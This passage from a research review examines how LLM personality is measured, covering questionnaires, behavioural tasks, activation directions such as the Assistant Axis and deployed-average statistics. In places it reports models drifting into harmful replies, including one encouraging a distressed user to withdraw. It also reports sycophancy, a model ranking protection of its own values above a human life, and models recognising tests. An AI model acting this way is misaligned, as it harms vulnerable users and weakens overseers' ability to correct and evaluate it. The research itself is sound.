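The cause is less certain. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that the answers make traits and values more prominent, and that these then influence the model's later replies. A tendency to present itself favourably could explain the model's lower sycophancy, but would not obviously lead it to take more risk.

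The researchers also did not compare the questionnaire with other text of the same length, such as 44 questions about geography. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that a neutral paragraph increased biased answers about as much as an anxious one, so text with no self-description might have had a similar effect on these tasks.

The Big Five results are also close to the midpoints of the results for the two versions of the other questionnaire. Those versions led to averages of 8.1 and 18.9 cards (midpoint 13.5) and sycophancy rates of 0% and 43% (midpoint 21.5%). Any questionnaire may shift behaviour by a similar amount, with the policy then pushing it one way or the other. But the same pattern would appear if the Big Five averages included runs with a policy in the input. The first explanation is more likely because the paper describes those sessions as free of policies, but checking the raw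 data would show which is right.

### The near-zero link with Big Five scores

Within a model, Big Five scores did not predict behaviour even in the same session. On the card game, sycophancy and honesty tasks, the best correlation for any trait was 0.06 or 0.07. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three gave a significant correlation, where chance alone would produce about four, and only one of the three was in the expected direction.

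Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that broad traits are unsuitable for predicting specific behaviours. In people, too, a broad trait rarely correlates above 0.20 with a specific behaviour.

But a correlation can only appear if the scores really differ between runs. These runs differed only in temperature, random seed and a short system prompt, and the trait scores had standard deviations between 0.13 and 0.21 points on the 1–5 scale. Scores from two sessions under the same settings correlated at 0.01 for openness and no higher than 0.10 for any trait. The differences between runs were therefore almost entirely retest noise, which cannot predict behaviour in another session.

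The researchers argue against this explanation by showing that the Big Five scales had acceptable Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items for a trait vary together. But an acceptable alpha doesn't show that a model would get the same score again. The models answered all 44 items in a single block, so a model that happened to start with high ratings could repeat them on later items. Its ratings would then be high together in that run and lower together in the next, which would produce a high alpha even though the score had changed.

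The researchers produced more real variation by giving the models 30 short character descriptions, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a youth pastor who enjoys video games. With these personas, the correlation between openness scores from different sessions rose from 0.01 to 0.61. But the correlation between openness and the expected behaviour stayed small even when both were measured in the same session, at 0.21 for the card game, −0.08 for honesty and 0.09 for implicit bias. This is reasonable evidence that answers about openness can change without a matching change in behaviour. Conscientiousness and neuroticism scores were barely consistent between sessions even with personas, so their low correlations with behaviour are much weaker evidence.

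These correlations also don't show whether behaviour changes after a conversation that shifts a score. The researchers did not test behaviour after a chat that reliably raises agreeableness by 0.4 points, which is different from a random fluctuation of 0.13. Big Five scores may still help people choose between models. Across the eleven models, those with higher average neuroticism took less risk in the card game, as people with higher neuroticism do. But the sample is small, and models with higher openness showed more implicit bias, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

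### Questionnaires against advice and realistic replies

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested models on giving advice, which is closer than a card game to what most people ask of a chatbot. They turned statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 scenarios. Each scenario offers two actions, one that fits the statement and one that goes against it. The 25 models replied in their own words, and a judge model decided which action each reply recommended.

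The models' self-ratings predicted their advice poorly. For example, they often rated themselves low on impulsiveness and agreed that people should think before acting, but then recommended impulsive actions.

Advice is only one kind of behaviour, and a cautious person may sensibly advise a friend to take a risk. The researchers reduced this problem by rewording the statements as advice. For example, they turned "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" into a recommendation that people who are upset at someone try to put themselves in that person's shoes.

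The advice varied little. Even in scenarios where people were evenly divided, a model's 20 replies agreed with each other more than 90% of the time on average, so a conversation that changed the underlying probabilities only slightly would leave most recommendations the same.

A measure based on probabilities could detect smaller changes. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applied one to eight open models. It used 104 real queries to chatbots and advice forums, each with five possible replies. In an earlier study, 681 people had filled in questionnaires and rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking, so a reply that appealed mainly to agreeable people could represent agreeableness.

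Song and colleagues calculated the probability that each model would write each reply. They scored each trait by averaging the logarithms of these probabilities over the replies linked to it, without asking the model about itself. They then ranked the five traits for each model, once by this score and once by its questionnaire answers.

The long and short versions of the Big Five Inventory produced similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.77. The ranking from reply probabilities correlated only 0.26 on average with the long version and 0.11 with the short one. Correlations for single models are unreliable because there are only five traits to rank, and those with the long version ranged from −0.50 to 0.90. The gap also appeared when ten values replaced the five traits, which makes it more convincing. People's questionnaire profiles did predict which replies they identified with,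 so the two methods measure related things.

The questionnaire items also make the trait they measure easy to recognise, while ordinary queries do not. Rewording the items to make the traits less obvious made the models' answers less consistent. The researchers also gave the models demographic personas, which changed the questionnaire answers much as demographic differences do in people, but did not change the reply probabilities in this way. This agrees with the result from Han and colleagues, who used a different kind of persona and a different measure of behaviour.

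### Finding a direction in activation space

Questionnaires and tasks both rely on what a model writes, but researchers can also measure its activations, as *The Pain Axis* does. At each layer, the activations for a token are a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. If replies written in one manner tend to lie apart from replies written in another, the line from one group to the other gives a direction, and researchers can measure a new reply's position along it.

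Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction that separates a model's default assistant character from other characters. They used three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The procedure had four steps:

1. They had each model play 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. Five prompts for each role and 240 questions gave 1,200 replies per role. The model also answered the same questions as itself.
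2. A judge model labelled how fully each reply was in character, and the researchers discarded replies that did not take on the role.
3. For each role, they averaged the activations over all the words of the remaining replies, usually at the model's middle layer. The result is one list of numbers per role, called a role vector.
4. They averaged the vectors of the fully played roles and subtracted the result from the average for the default assistant. The difference is the Assistant Axis.

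To project a reply onto the axis, they averaged its activations to get a vector h, then took the dot product of h with v, the axis scaled to length 1. The projection is h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …, with one term for each component of the vectors.

As an invented example, suppose each reply is represented by only two numbers. Default replies average (4, 1) and role-play replies average (1, 5). The difference is (3, −4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, −0.8). A reply at (4, 1) has a projection of 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6, and a reply at (2, 4) has a projection of 1.2 − 3.2 = −2.0, so the second reply is further from the default assistant.

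The researchers also used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the role vectors differed most from one another. This direction was close to the Assistant Axis in all three models, with ghosts, bards and tricksters toward one end and consultants, reviewers and analysts toward the other. The axis was therefore not simply a result of choosing the default assistant as the starting point.

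### Drift during a conversation

Lu and colleagues then measured how far the default assistant moved along the axis in ordinary conversations. Three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) played the user. For each pairing, they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with no system prompt for the model under test.

The models stayed close to their default character in conversations about coding and writing, but moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern held for all three models and all three simulated users. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept a model near its default character, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe its inner experience moved it away.

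The models' positions depended mostly on the user's latest message. The researchers represented the meaning of each user message as numbers and used these to predict the model's position in its next reply. The predictions explained between 53% and 77% of the variance in position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Some of this success may come from identifying the type of conversation, because a message about grief rarely appears in a coding session. Earlier turns can also still matter, because they influence what the user writes next.

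In one conversation, Qwen was first told to play a broker of illegal financial information, and its replies started far from the assistant end. After several requests for ordinary explanations, it returned to its default, with the projection back in the normal range. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier ones.

### Harmful replies away from the assistant end

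To test whether the position predicts behaviour, Lu and colleagues gave the models 2,750 opening turns, each combining a role with an unrelated question, and followed each with one of 440 harmful requests. The projection of the first reply onto the axis correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the share of second replies that were harmful (15–27% of the variance). Models near the assistant end rarely gave harmful replies. Farther away, the rate depended on the role, and models playing a demon gave more harmful replies than models playing an angel at a similar distance. The axis therefore measures how far a model has moved from its default character, but not which character it has moved toward.

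The researchers also changed the activations directly, which is stronger evidence that the position affects behaviour. Their method, called activation capping, sets a minimum projection τ and moves any activation below it back up to that minimum:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

In the two-number example, the reply at (2, 4) had a projection of −2.0. With τ set to 0.5, the formula adds 2.5 times v, which moves the activation to (3.5, 2) and raises its projection to 0.5. Activations already above the minimum stay the same.

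Capping reduced harmful replies to prompts that assigned a dangerous persona by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, without lowering their scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The evidence for drift in ordinary conversation is limited to a handful of cases. In one, Llama eventually encouraged a simulated user in severe distress to withdraw from the world. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

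The experiments used simulated users and open models without reasoning (the researchers switched off Qwen 3's reasoning), so they don't show how far today's leading models drift.

### Activations and questionnaire scores

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach that Lu and colleagues adapted. It finds a direction for a single trait, such as sycophancy, by comparing a model's activations in replies that show the trait with those in replies that don't. Chen and colleagues then projected the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had begun its reply, onto this direction to predict how strongly the reply would show the trait. The predictions were better for prompts that openly encouraged or discouraged the trait than for prompts with subtler differences.

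None of the experiments described here compared these projections with questionnaire trait scores after the same conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues leave the link between self-reports, behaviour and activations to future work, partly because researchers outside the companies can't read the activations of closed models.

Lu and colleagues' nearest result comes from base models, which have had no post-training. They added the Assistant Axis to the activations of two base models and had them complete sentences such as "I would describe myself as". Both models used more words associated with agreeableness, such as "friendly" and "kind". Gemma also used fewer words associated with extraversion and neuroticism, and Llama used fewer associated with openness. If the axis has the same effect in chat models, drift away from the assistant end should lower their agreeableness scores. This inference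 is uncertain, because in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, adding emotional patterns to models' activations barely changed what the models reported about themselves.

Researchers comparing projections with scores would also need to choose carefully when to take the projection. If a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the latest message, a questionnaire item can change that position too. An item with fixed answer options resembles the bounded requests that kept models near the assistant end, so the model might return toward its default character while it answers. Its trait scores would then look steady even though its replies in the conversation had drifted. Projecting both the last ordinary reply and the questionnaire answer onto the axis would show whether this happens.

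## Measuring character when every real use has a history

Researchers have to decide what conversation, if any, comes before a measurement, whether they use questionnaires, tasks or activations. Cold administration uses none, but chatbot users usually get replies partway through a conversation.

### What a cold score covers

A cold trait score describes how a model answers in an empty session, after whatever short instruction opens the test. Researchers can use it to check whether an update changed those answers, or to compare two models under the same conditions. To claim that a model is agreeable in general, they have to assume that an empty session gives about the same score as a typical real session.

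Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested a similar assumption about preferences. Five models chose between two countries (which has better vibes, which is more democratic) and between two outcomes, such as saving a life or receiving money. They did this either with no task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. With no task, all five models favoured countries of the Global North more than they did on average across the five conditions. For the outcomes, the no-task condition differed more from the other conditions than any except the Reddit post did.

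A test with no task can therefore miss preferences that appear in use. While writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions while writing a vlog script, and for none in the other three conditions.

These conditions were sentences placed around a question, not earlier messages. In an exploratory test closer to personality, nine models each wrote 2,500 texts, which the researchers scored for the Big Five. The models' ranking on each trait changed between conditions, but their scores changed little, with a median difference from the baseline of 0.3 percentage points. For traits that show in ordinary writing, the error from testing without a task may be small.

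### The deployed average

Claims about use need a different number, the deployed average, which is the mean trait score over the conversations a model actually has. Researchers can calculate it by sorting those conversations into types. If p_k is the share of conversations of type k, and m_k is the average trait score after them, the deployed average is

D = Σ p_k m_k

The example below is invented. The scores are for agreeableness, on the 1–5 scale, and the model's cold score is 4.2.

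| Conversation type | Share | Average score | Standard deviation within type | Share × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and editing | 45% | 3.6 | 0.2 | 1.62 |
| Factual questions | 30% | 3.8 | 0.2 | 1.14 |
| Personal advice | 20% | 4.4 | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| Arguments and complaints | 5% | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Deployed average | | | | 3.79 |

The cold score is 0.41 points higher than the deployed average and does not match any of the four types. The size of the error depends on what people use the model for. If a company puts the same model in a companion app where 70% of conversations are personal advice, 15% factual questions, 10% arguments and 5% coding, the deployed average is 4.13 and the cold score is nearly right.

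Researchers also have to decide whether to weight conversations or messages equally. If they weight conversations equally, a request for one synonym counts as much as an evening of advice. If they weight messages equally and advice conversations are four times as long as the others, the average in the table rises from 3.79 to 4.02.

The average does not show how much the scores vary. Their total variance has two parts:

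Var = Σ p_k s_k² + Σ p_k (m_k − D)²

Here s_k is the standard deviation within type k. The first sum is the variance within types (0.061 in the example) and the second is the variance between types (0.122), so about two-thirds of the total variance comes from the type of conversation. *EigenBench* (2025) uses the same identity, the law of total variance, to separate the effects of the model and an assigned persona on value-alignment scores.

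The share of variance in scores that lies between types of conversation, rather than within them, depends on how finely researchers divide the conversations. It rises from zero when all conversations count as one type to everything except retest noise when each conversation is its own type. Researchers should therefore choose the types before they see any scores.

### The case for the cold profile

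Some researchers treat the profile measured without prior conversation as the model's character and later shifts as noise. This test takes little compute, and anyone can repeat it under the same conditions. Doctors measure blood pressure at rest for a similar reason. The resting value is not the average over a day, but it lets them compare patients.

Scores can also be very steady when the input doesn't change. Haase and colleagues ran each of their prompts for eating-disorder patients 50 times in separate conversations. For five of the six models, the standard deviation averaged 2–4% of the mean, and 30% of the combinations of item and condition produced the same score in all 50 runs.

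A model can be steady under one set of conditions and still change systematically under another. Noise has no consistent direction, so it cancels out over many runs. But the shifts Xing and colleagues measured followed the user's character, and when Trhlik and colleagues tested five models, the no-task condition moved all of them in the same direction. Trhlik and colleagues also compared the effect of the task with ordinary noise in Llama 3.3 70B. Changing the task made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, rewording the question in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature in 8 of 150.

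More cold runs would not close the gap between the cold score and the deployed average. If retest noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, fifty cold runs give the invented model a score of 4.2 with a standard error of 0.02, but its deployed average is still 3.79. The cold score can also change with the prompt. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that scores on two IPIP questionnaires varied widely when the researchers rewrote the prompts. A cold profile is still a useful reference point if researchers report the prompt that produced it.

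### Character as a distribution over situations

Psychologists faced a similar problem with people, whose behaviour varies greatly from moment to moment. Whole Trait Theory describes a trait as a distribution of momentary states around a stable level. An extraverted person is sometimes quiet, but talkative more often than most people. *Personas Are Not People* (2026), drawing partly on this theory, models behaviour as Y = τ + s(X) + ε, where τ is the stable level, s(X) is the response to situation X, and ε is noise.

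On this view, a model that is playful in small talk and firm in a negotiation can still have a single character. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, gave agents the same personality prompts in four settings: small talk, a refund dispute, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and a reply to someone in distress. In the artworks task, extraverted agents reached agreement in 80% of dialogues and introverted agents in 40%. In the refund dispute, extraverted agents reached agreement in 10% and introverted agents in 20%. The researchers interpret such differences as adaptation, but say further work must show whether it works as it does in people. All the percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten dialogues per figure, so the gap in the refund dispute may be a single dialogue.

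Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, proposed that models have a "distributed personality". It consists of the mean and variance of their scores and depends on context. They gave four models the BFI-2, a 60-item successor to the Big Five Inventory, 100 times each, and then three reworded versions of it. On agreeableness, where total scores range from 12 to 60, DeepSeek averaged 57.9 with a variance of 1.7, and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40.7 with a variance of 9.3.

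This spread comes from repeating the same questionnaire, so it is retest noise (the ε in the formula), whereas Whole Trait Theory is mainly about s(X). The evidence for the shape of the distribution is also circular. Wang and colleagues concluded that ChatGLM3-6B's extraversion scores looked normally distributed, but they based this on a normal curve drawn from the scores' mean and standard deviation, which would look normal whatever the actual distribution of the scores.

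A distribution of scores also describes a model only if it is repeatable, because even random scores have a mean and a variance. Researchers could test this by splitting a sample of conversations in half and checking whether each conversation type's average score in one half predicts its average in the other.

The data cannot determine the stable level τ, because adding 0.3 to τ and subtracting 0.3 from every response s(X) leaves all the predicted scores the same. Researchers can set τ by requiring the responses to average zero over a stated mix of conversations, which makes τ the deployed average. In the invented example, τ is 3.79 and the response to personal advice is +0.61. In the companion app, τ is 4.13 and the response to personal advice is +0.27, although the model answers exactly as before. The average score for each type of conversation is the same in both products, so the list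 of averages describes the model better than τ, which also depends on the model's users.

The evidence that people vary this much is also less secure than it looks. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, took three Reddit posts from each of 1,667 users and had GPT-4o rate the authors on 26 scales. They calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from lasting differences between people:

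ICC = Var(τ) / (Var(τ) + Var(σ) + Var(ε))

Here σ is the person's state and ε is measurement error. The ICC averaged 0.26 to 0.28, depending on how the researchers extracted features from the posts, so 72–74% of the variance was within persons. That share includes measurement error, though, which may be large, because scores for the same scale from the two extraction methods correlated at only 0.06 on average. The researchers argue that noise would not give such similar results on all 26 scales and with both methods. But it could if the final ratings, which GPT-4o produced for both methods, were noisy throughout.

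Harry and colleagues also gave three models value-laden questions together with one of six psychological profiles of the user, and the models answered much the same for each profile. This seems to conflict with the mirroring that Xing and colleagues found, but reading a profile in a prompt differs from talking with a cynical user for ten turns, and a model's advice can stay the same while its ratings of itself change.

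### The case against questionnaires

A more radical view is that questionnaires do not measure character in models at all, with or without a prior conversation. Song and colleagues found that questionnaire profiles barely matched the models' reply probabilities. On the questionnaire, a model's answers to items for the same trait agreed with one another, which others have taken as a sign of a stable disposition, but that agreement disappeared in the reply probabilities.

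Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, suggest what the questionnaires may be measuring instead. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, empathy and well-being, sending one item per request. They used principal component analysis to find the main differences between the models. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the scores, and the second for 12.0%.

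The first component seems to partly reflect how readily a model claims to have experiences. Human raters judged what a person claims about themselves by agreeing with each item. Agreement with items about inner life tended to go with high scores on the component, and agreement with items describing socially desirable qualities with low scores. When the researchers told the models to answer as a typical human, the models' answers differed less, especially on items about imagery and inner speech. One model can therefore score higher than another on several scales because it accepts statements about feelings more readily. Models from the same company can differ widely on the component. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34.

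The same thing might happen within one model. A conversation that casts it as a therapy client could make it more likely to agree with any statement about feelings, which would change its scores on many scales together. But Plisiecki and colleagues studied differences between models, not changes after a conversation, and the raters' judgements explained only 22.1% of the variance in how closely items were related to the component.

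These findings are good reasons not to predict behaviour from a questionnaire score, but replacing the questionnaire would not remove the effect of context. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, had a judge model rate GPT-5.2's part in ten-turn dialogues. Even with no assigned personality, the model appeared more conscientious as a salesperson or customer than as a chat partner, and more open as a chat partner. The formula for the deployed average works just as well with other measures. For example, m_k could be the rate at which a model gives way to a user who disagrees, measured after each type of conversation.

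### Why studies disagree about larger models

Some experiments found that larger models are steadier, while others found that they change more. These results can all be true of the same model because the experiments measured different things.

| What the researchers measured | Source | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Spread between repeated runs | Wang and colleagues | Mostly smaller |
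| Spread across rewordings, with history | Tosato and colleagues | Smaller |
| How closely the score follows the user | Xing and colleagues | Stronger overall, mixed within model families |
| Change between points in a conversation | Choi and colleagues | More often significant, except in Qwen2 |
| Change between tasks | Trhlik and colleagues | More often significant |

In the formula Y = τ + s(X) + ε, the first two rows concern ε and the other three mainly concern s(X). A larger model may give the same answer every time to the same input and also take more account of what the input contains. The survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) reports that, among versions of Google's Flan-PaLM with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, the larger ones had more reliable personality scores. This is another kind of steadiness, which concerns how consistently a model answers the items and does not show how it responds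 to a conversation.

The pattern for repeated runs also has exceptions. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, ChatGLM3-6B and GPT-4o both had a variance of 5.1 on extraversion, although GPT-4o is presumably much larger.

If a larger model's answers vary less between runs, it can also seem to change more when researchers count significant changes, just as low variation inflated Cohen's d for GPT-3.5. With 20 tests before a conversation and 20 after, a shift of 0.2 is highly significant if the standard deviation between runs is 0.1, but not significant if it is 0.4.

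The outcome rankings in Trhlik and colleagues' study show this pattern. Between tasks, outcomes moved an average of 2.7 places in Llama 3.1 8B's ranking and 2.6 places in Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but 12% of Llama's changes were significant, compared with 33% of Claude's. In the larger Llama 3.3 70B's ranking, outcomes moved only 1.5 places, and 17% of the changes were significant.

But noise does not explain the whole difference. The researchers calculated how much of one outcome each model would trade for another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across tasks was 3.7 times the lowest for Claude and 1.7 times for Llama 3.1 8B. The two models also come from different companies and were trained differently, so the gap may not be due to size.

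### A protocol for measuring scores in use

Researchers who want to measure a model's average answers in deployment should start with real conversations that people had with that model, unlike those in Xing and colleagues' WildChat check, because users respond to what the model writes. A simple method is to draw replies at random from the logs and keep the transcript up to each one. Long conversations then get more weight, as they do in actual use, and the model is tested partway through conversations as well as at the end.

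Each real transcript needs a neutral one with the same number of messages and about the same number of words. This separates the effect of length from that of content, which can work in opposite directions. If the invented model scores 4.2 with no prior conversation, 4.0 after a neutral conversation and 4.4 after personal advice, length lowered the score by 0.2 and content raised it by 0.4, although the overall change is only 0.2. No subject is perfectly neutral, so researchers should use several, such as train timetables and plant care, and report how much the scores differ between them.

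Researchers also have to measure retest noise by asking each item more than once on the same transcript, at the temperature people use. They do not need many repeats. If σ_c is the standard deviation between conversations of one type and σ_e is the retest noise, then with n conversations and r repeats, the standard error of the type's average is

√(σ_c² / n + σ_e² / (n r))

In the invented example, personal advice has a total variance of 0.09. If retest noise accounts for 0.0225 of that, the other 0.0675 comes from differences between conversations. The table shows three ways to use 200 runs of the questionnaire.

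| Conversations | Repeats of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.028 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.021 |

A single repeat gives the most precise average, but researchers can't use it to separate noise from real differences between conversations, so two repeats are a reasonable compromise.

The model should answer each item on a separate copy of the transcript, so that answering one item doesn't affect its later answers or behaviour. Researchers can then test behaviour on another copy, for example by having a user object to the model's last answer.

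Self-reports need to be paired with observer ratings, because the two can diverge during a conversation, as they did in the experiment by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues. But when the observer is a model, its ratings can be consistent without being accurate. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) had models rate people's traits from 555 interviews and compared the ratings with the people's own questionnaire answers. The models gave similar ratings on repeated runs, but the correlation with people's answers never exceeded 0.27. Some of the mismatch may come from the questionnaire, which had only ten items.

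Judges may also disagree with each other. When Nagao and colleagues compared two judge models on the same dialogues, the correlation between their scores was 0.90 for neuroticism and 0.50 for agreeableness. Researchers should therefore use more than one judge and have people rate a sample of the replies.

Observers may also be rating the task rather than the model. A salesperson's replies about delivery dates look conscientious whichever model writes them. Researchers could separate the effects of task and model by having another model write the next reply in the same conversations, then asking observers to rate both replies without knowing which model wrote which.

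The final report should give the average score, spread and number of conversations for each type of conversation, along with the deployed average and the shares used to calculate it. A company with different users can then recalculate the average with its own shares. Trhlik and colleagues similarly ask researchers studying preferences to report any claim about a model together with the contexts that produced it.

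### Cost, privacy and test recognition

The protocol is affordable for a company but expensive for a small research group. It takes 70,400 requests to give 44 items twice after each of 100 real conversations of four types and after a neutral partner for each conversation. If the average transcript has 10,000 tokens, that is about 700 million input tokens, although providers often charge less for text repeated from an earlier request. The number of requests is not unusual, since Trhlik and colleagues collected more than 1.2 million choices, though with shorter prompts.

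Kovač and colleagues needed about 300,000 requests to test one model on one set of characters, so they studied the effect of conversation length in only one model, Mixtral 8x7B. A ten-item questionnaire would reduce the number of requests to 16,000, but with only two items per trait, a single unusual answer could move a trait's score by two points.

Real conversations also contain medical questions, names and family quarrels, and the people who wrote them did not expect researchers to replay them. Developers have the logs and could run the protocol internally, then publish only the results for each type of conversation. Outside researchers mostly have to use public collections, whose users may not be typical, or simulated users, who tend to be more extreme than real ones.

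Some developers already test whether context changes a model's choices. According to Trhlik and colleagues, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on its tests of the model, says that choices between pairs of options shifted substantially depending on who asked and how. They note that the test covered one model family and a narrow scenario about the model's welfare. The test concerned the framing of the question, so it doesn't show how choices or trait scores change over a long conversation.

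Models may also recognise a questionnaire in the middle of a conversation. A request to rate "Worry about things" from 1 to 5 is a more obvious change of subject after forty messages about a database than after a talk about anxiety. Recognition could therefore make a model's answers differ between the two types of conversation even if its character were the same in both. Asking the model afterwards, in a separate copy of each conversation, whether the item looked like a test would show how often it recognises the questionnaire in each type.

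Researchers could disguise the items as ordinary questions, but Song and colleagues found that less obvious wording made the answers less consistent, so a disguised item may no longer measure the same thing. Observer ratings avoid the problem if judges read only replies the model wrote before any item appeared. If self-reports differ between types of conversation but ratings of the earlier replies do not, one possible explanation is that the model recognized the test.
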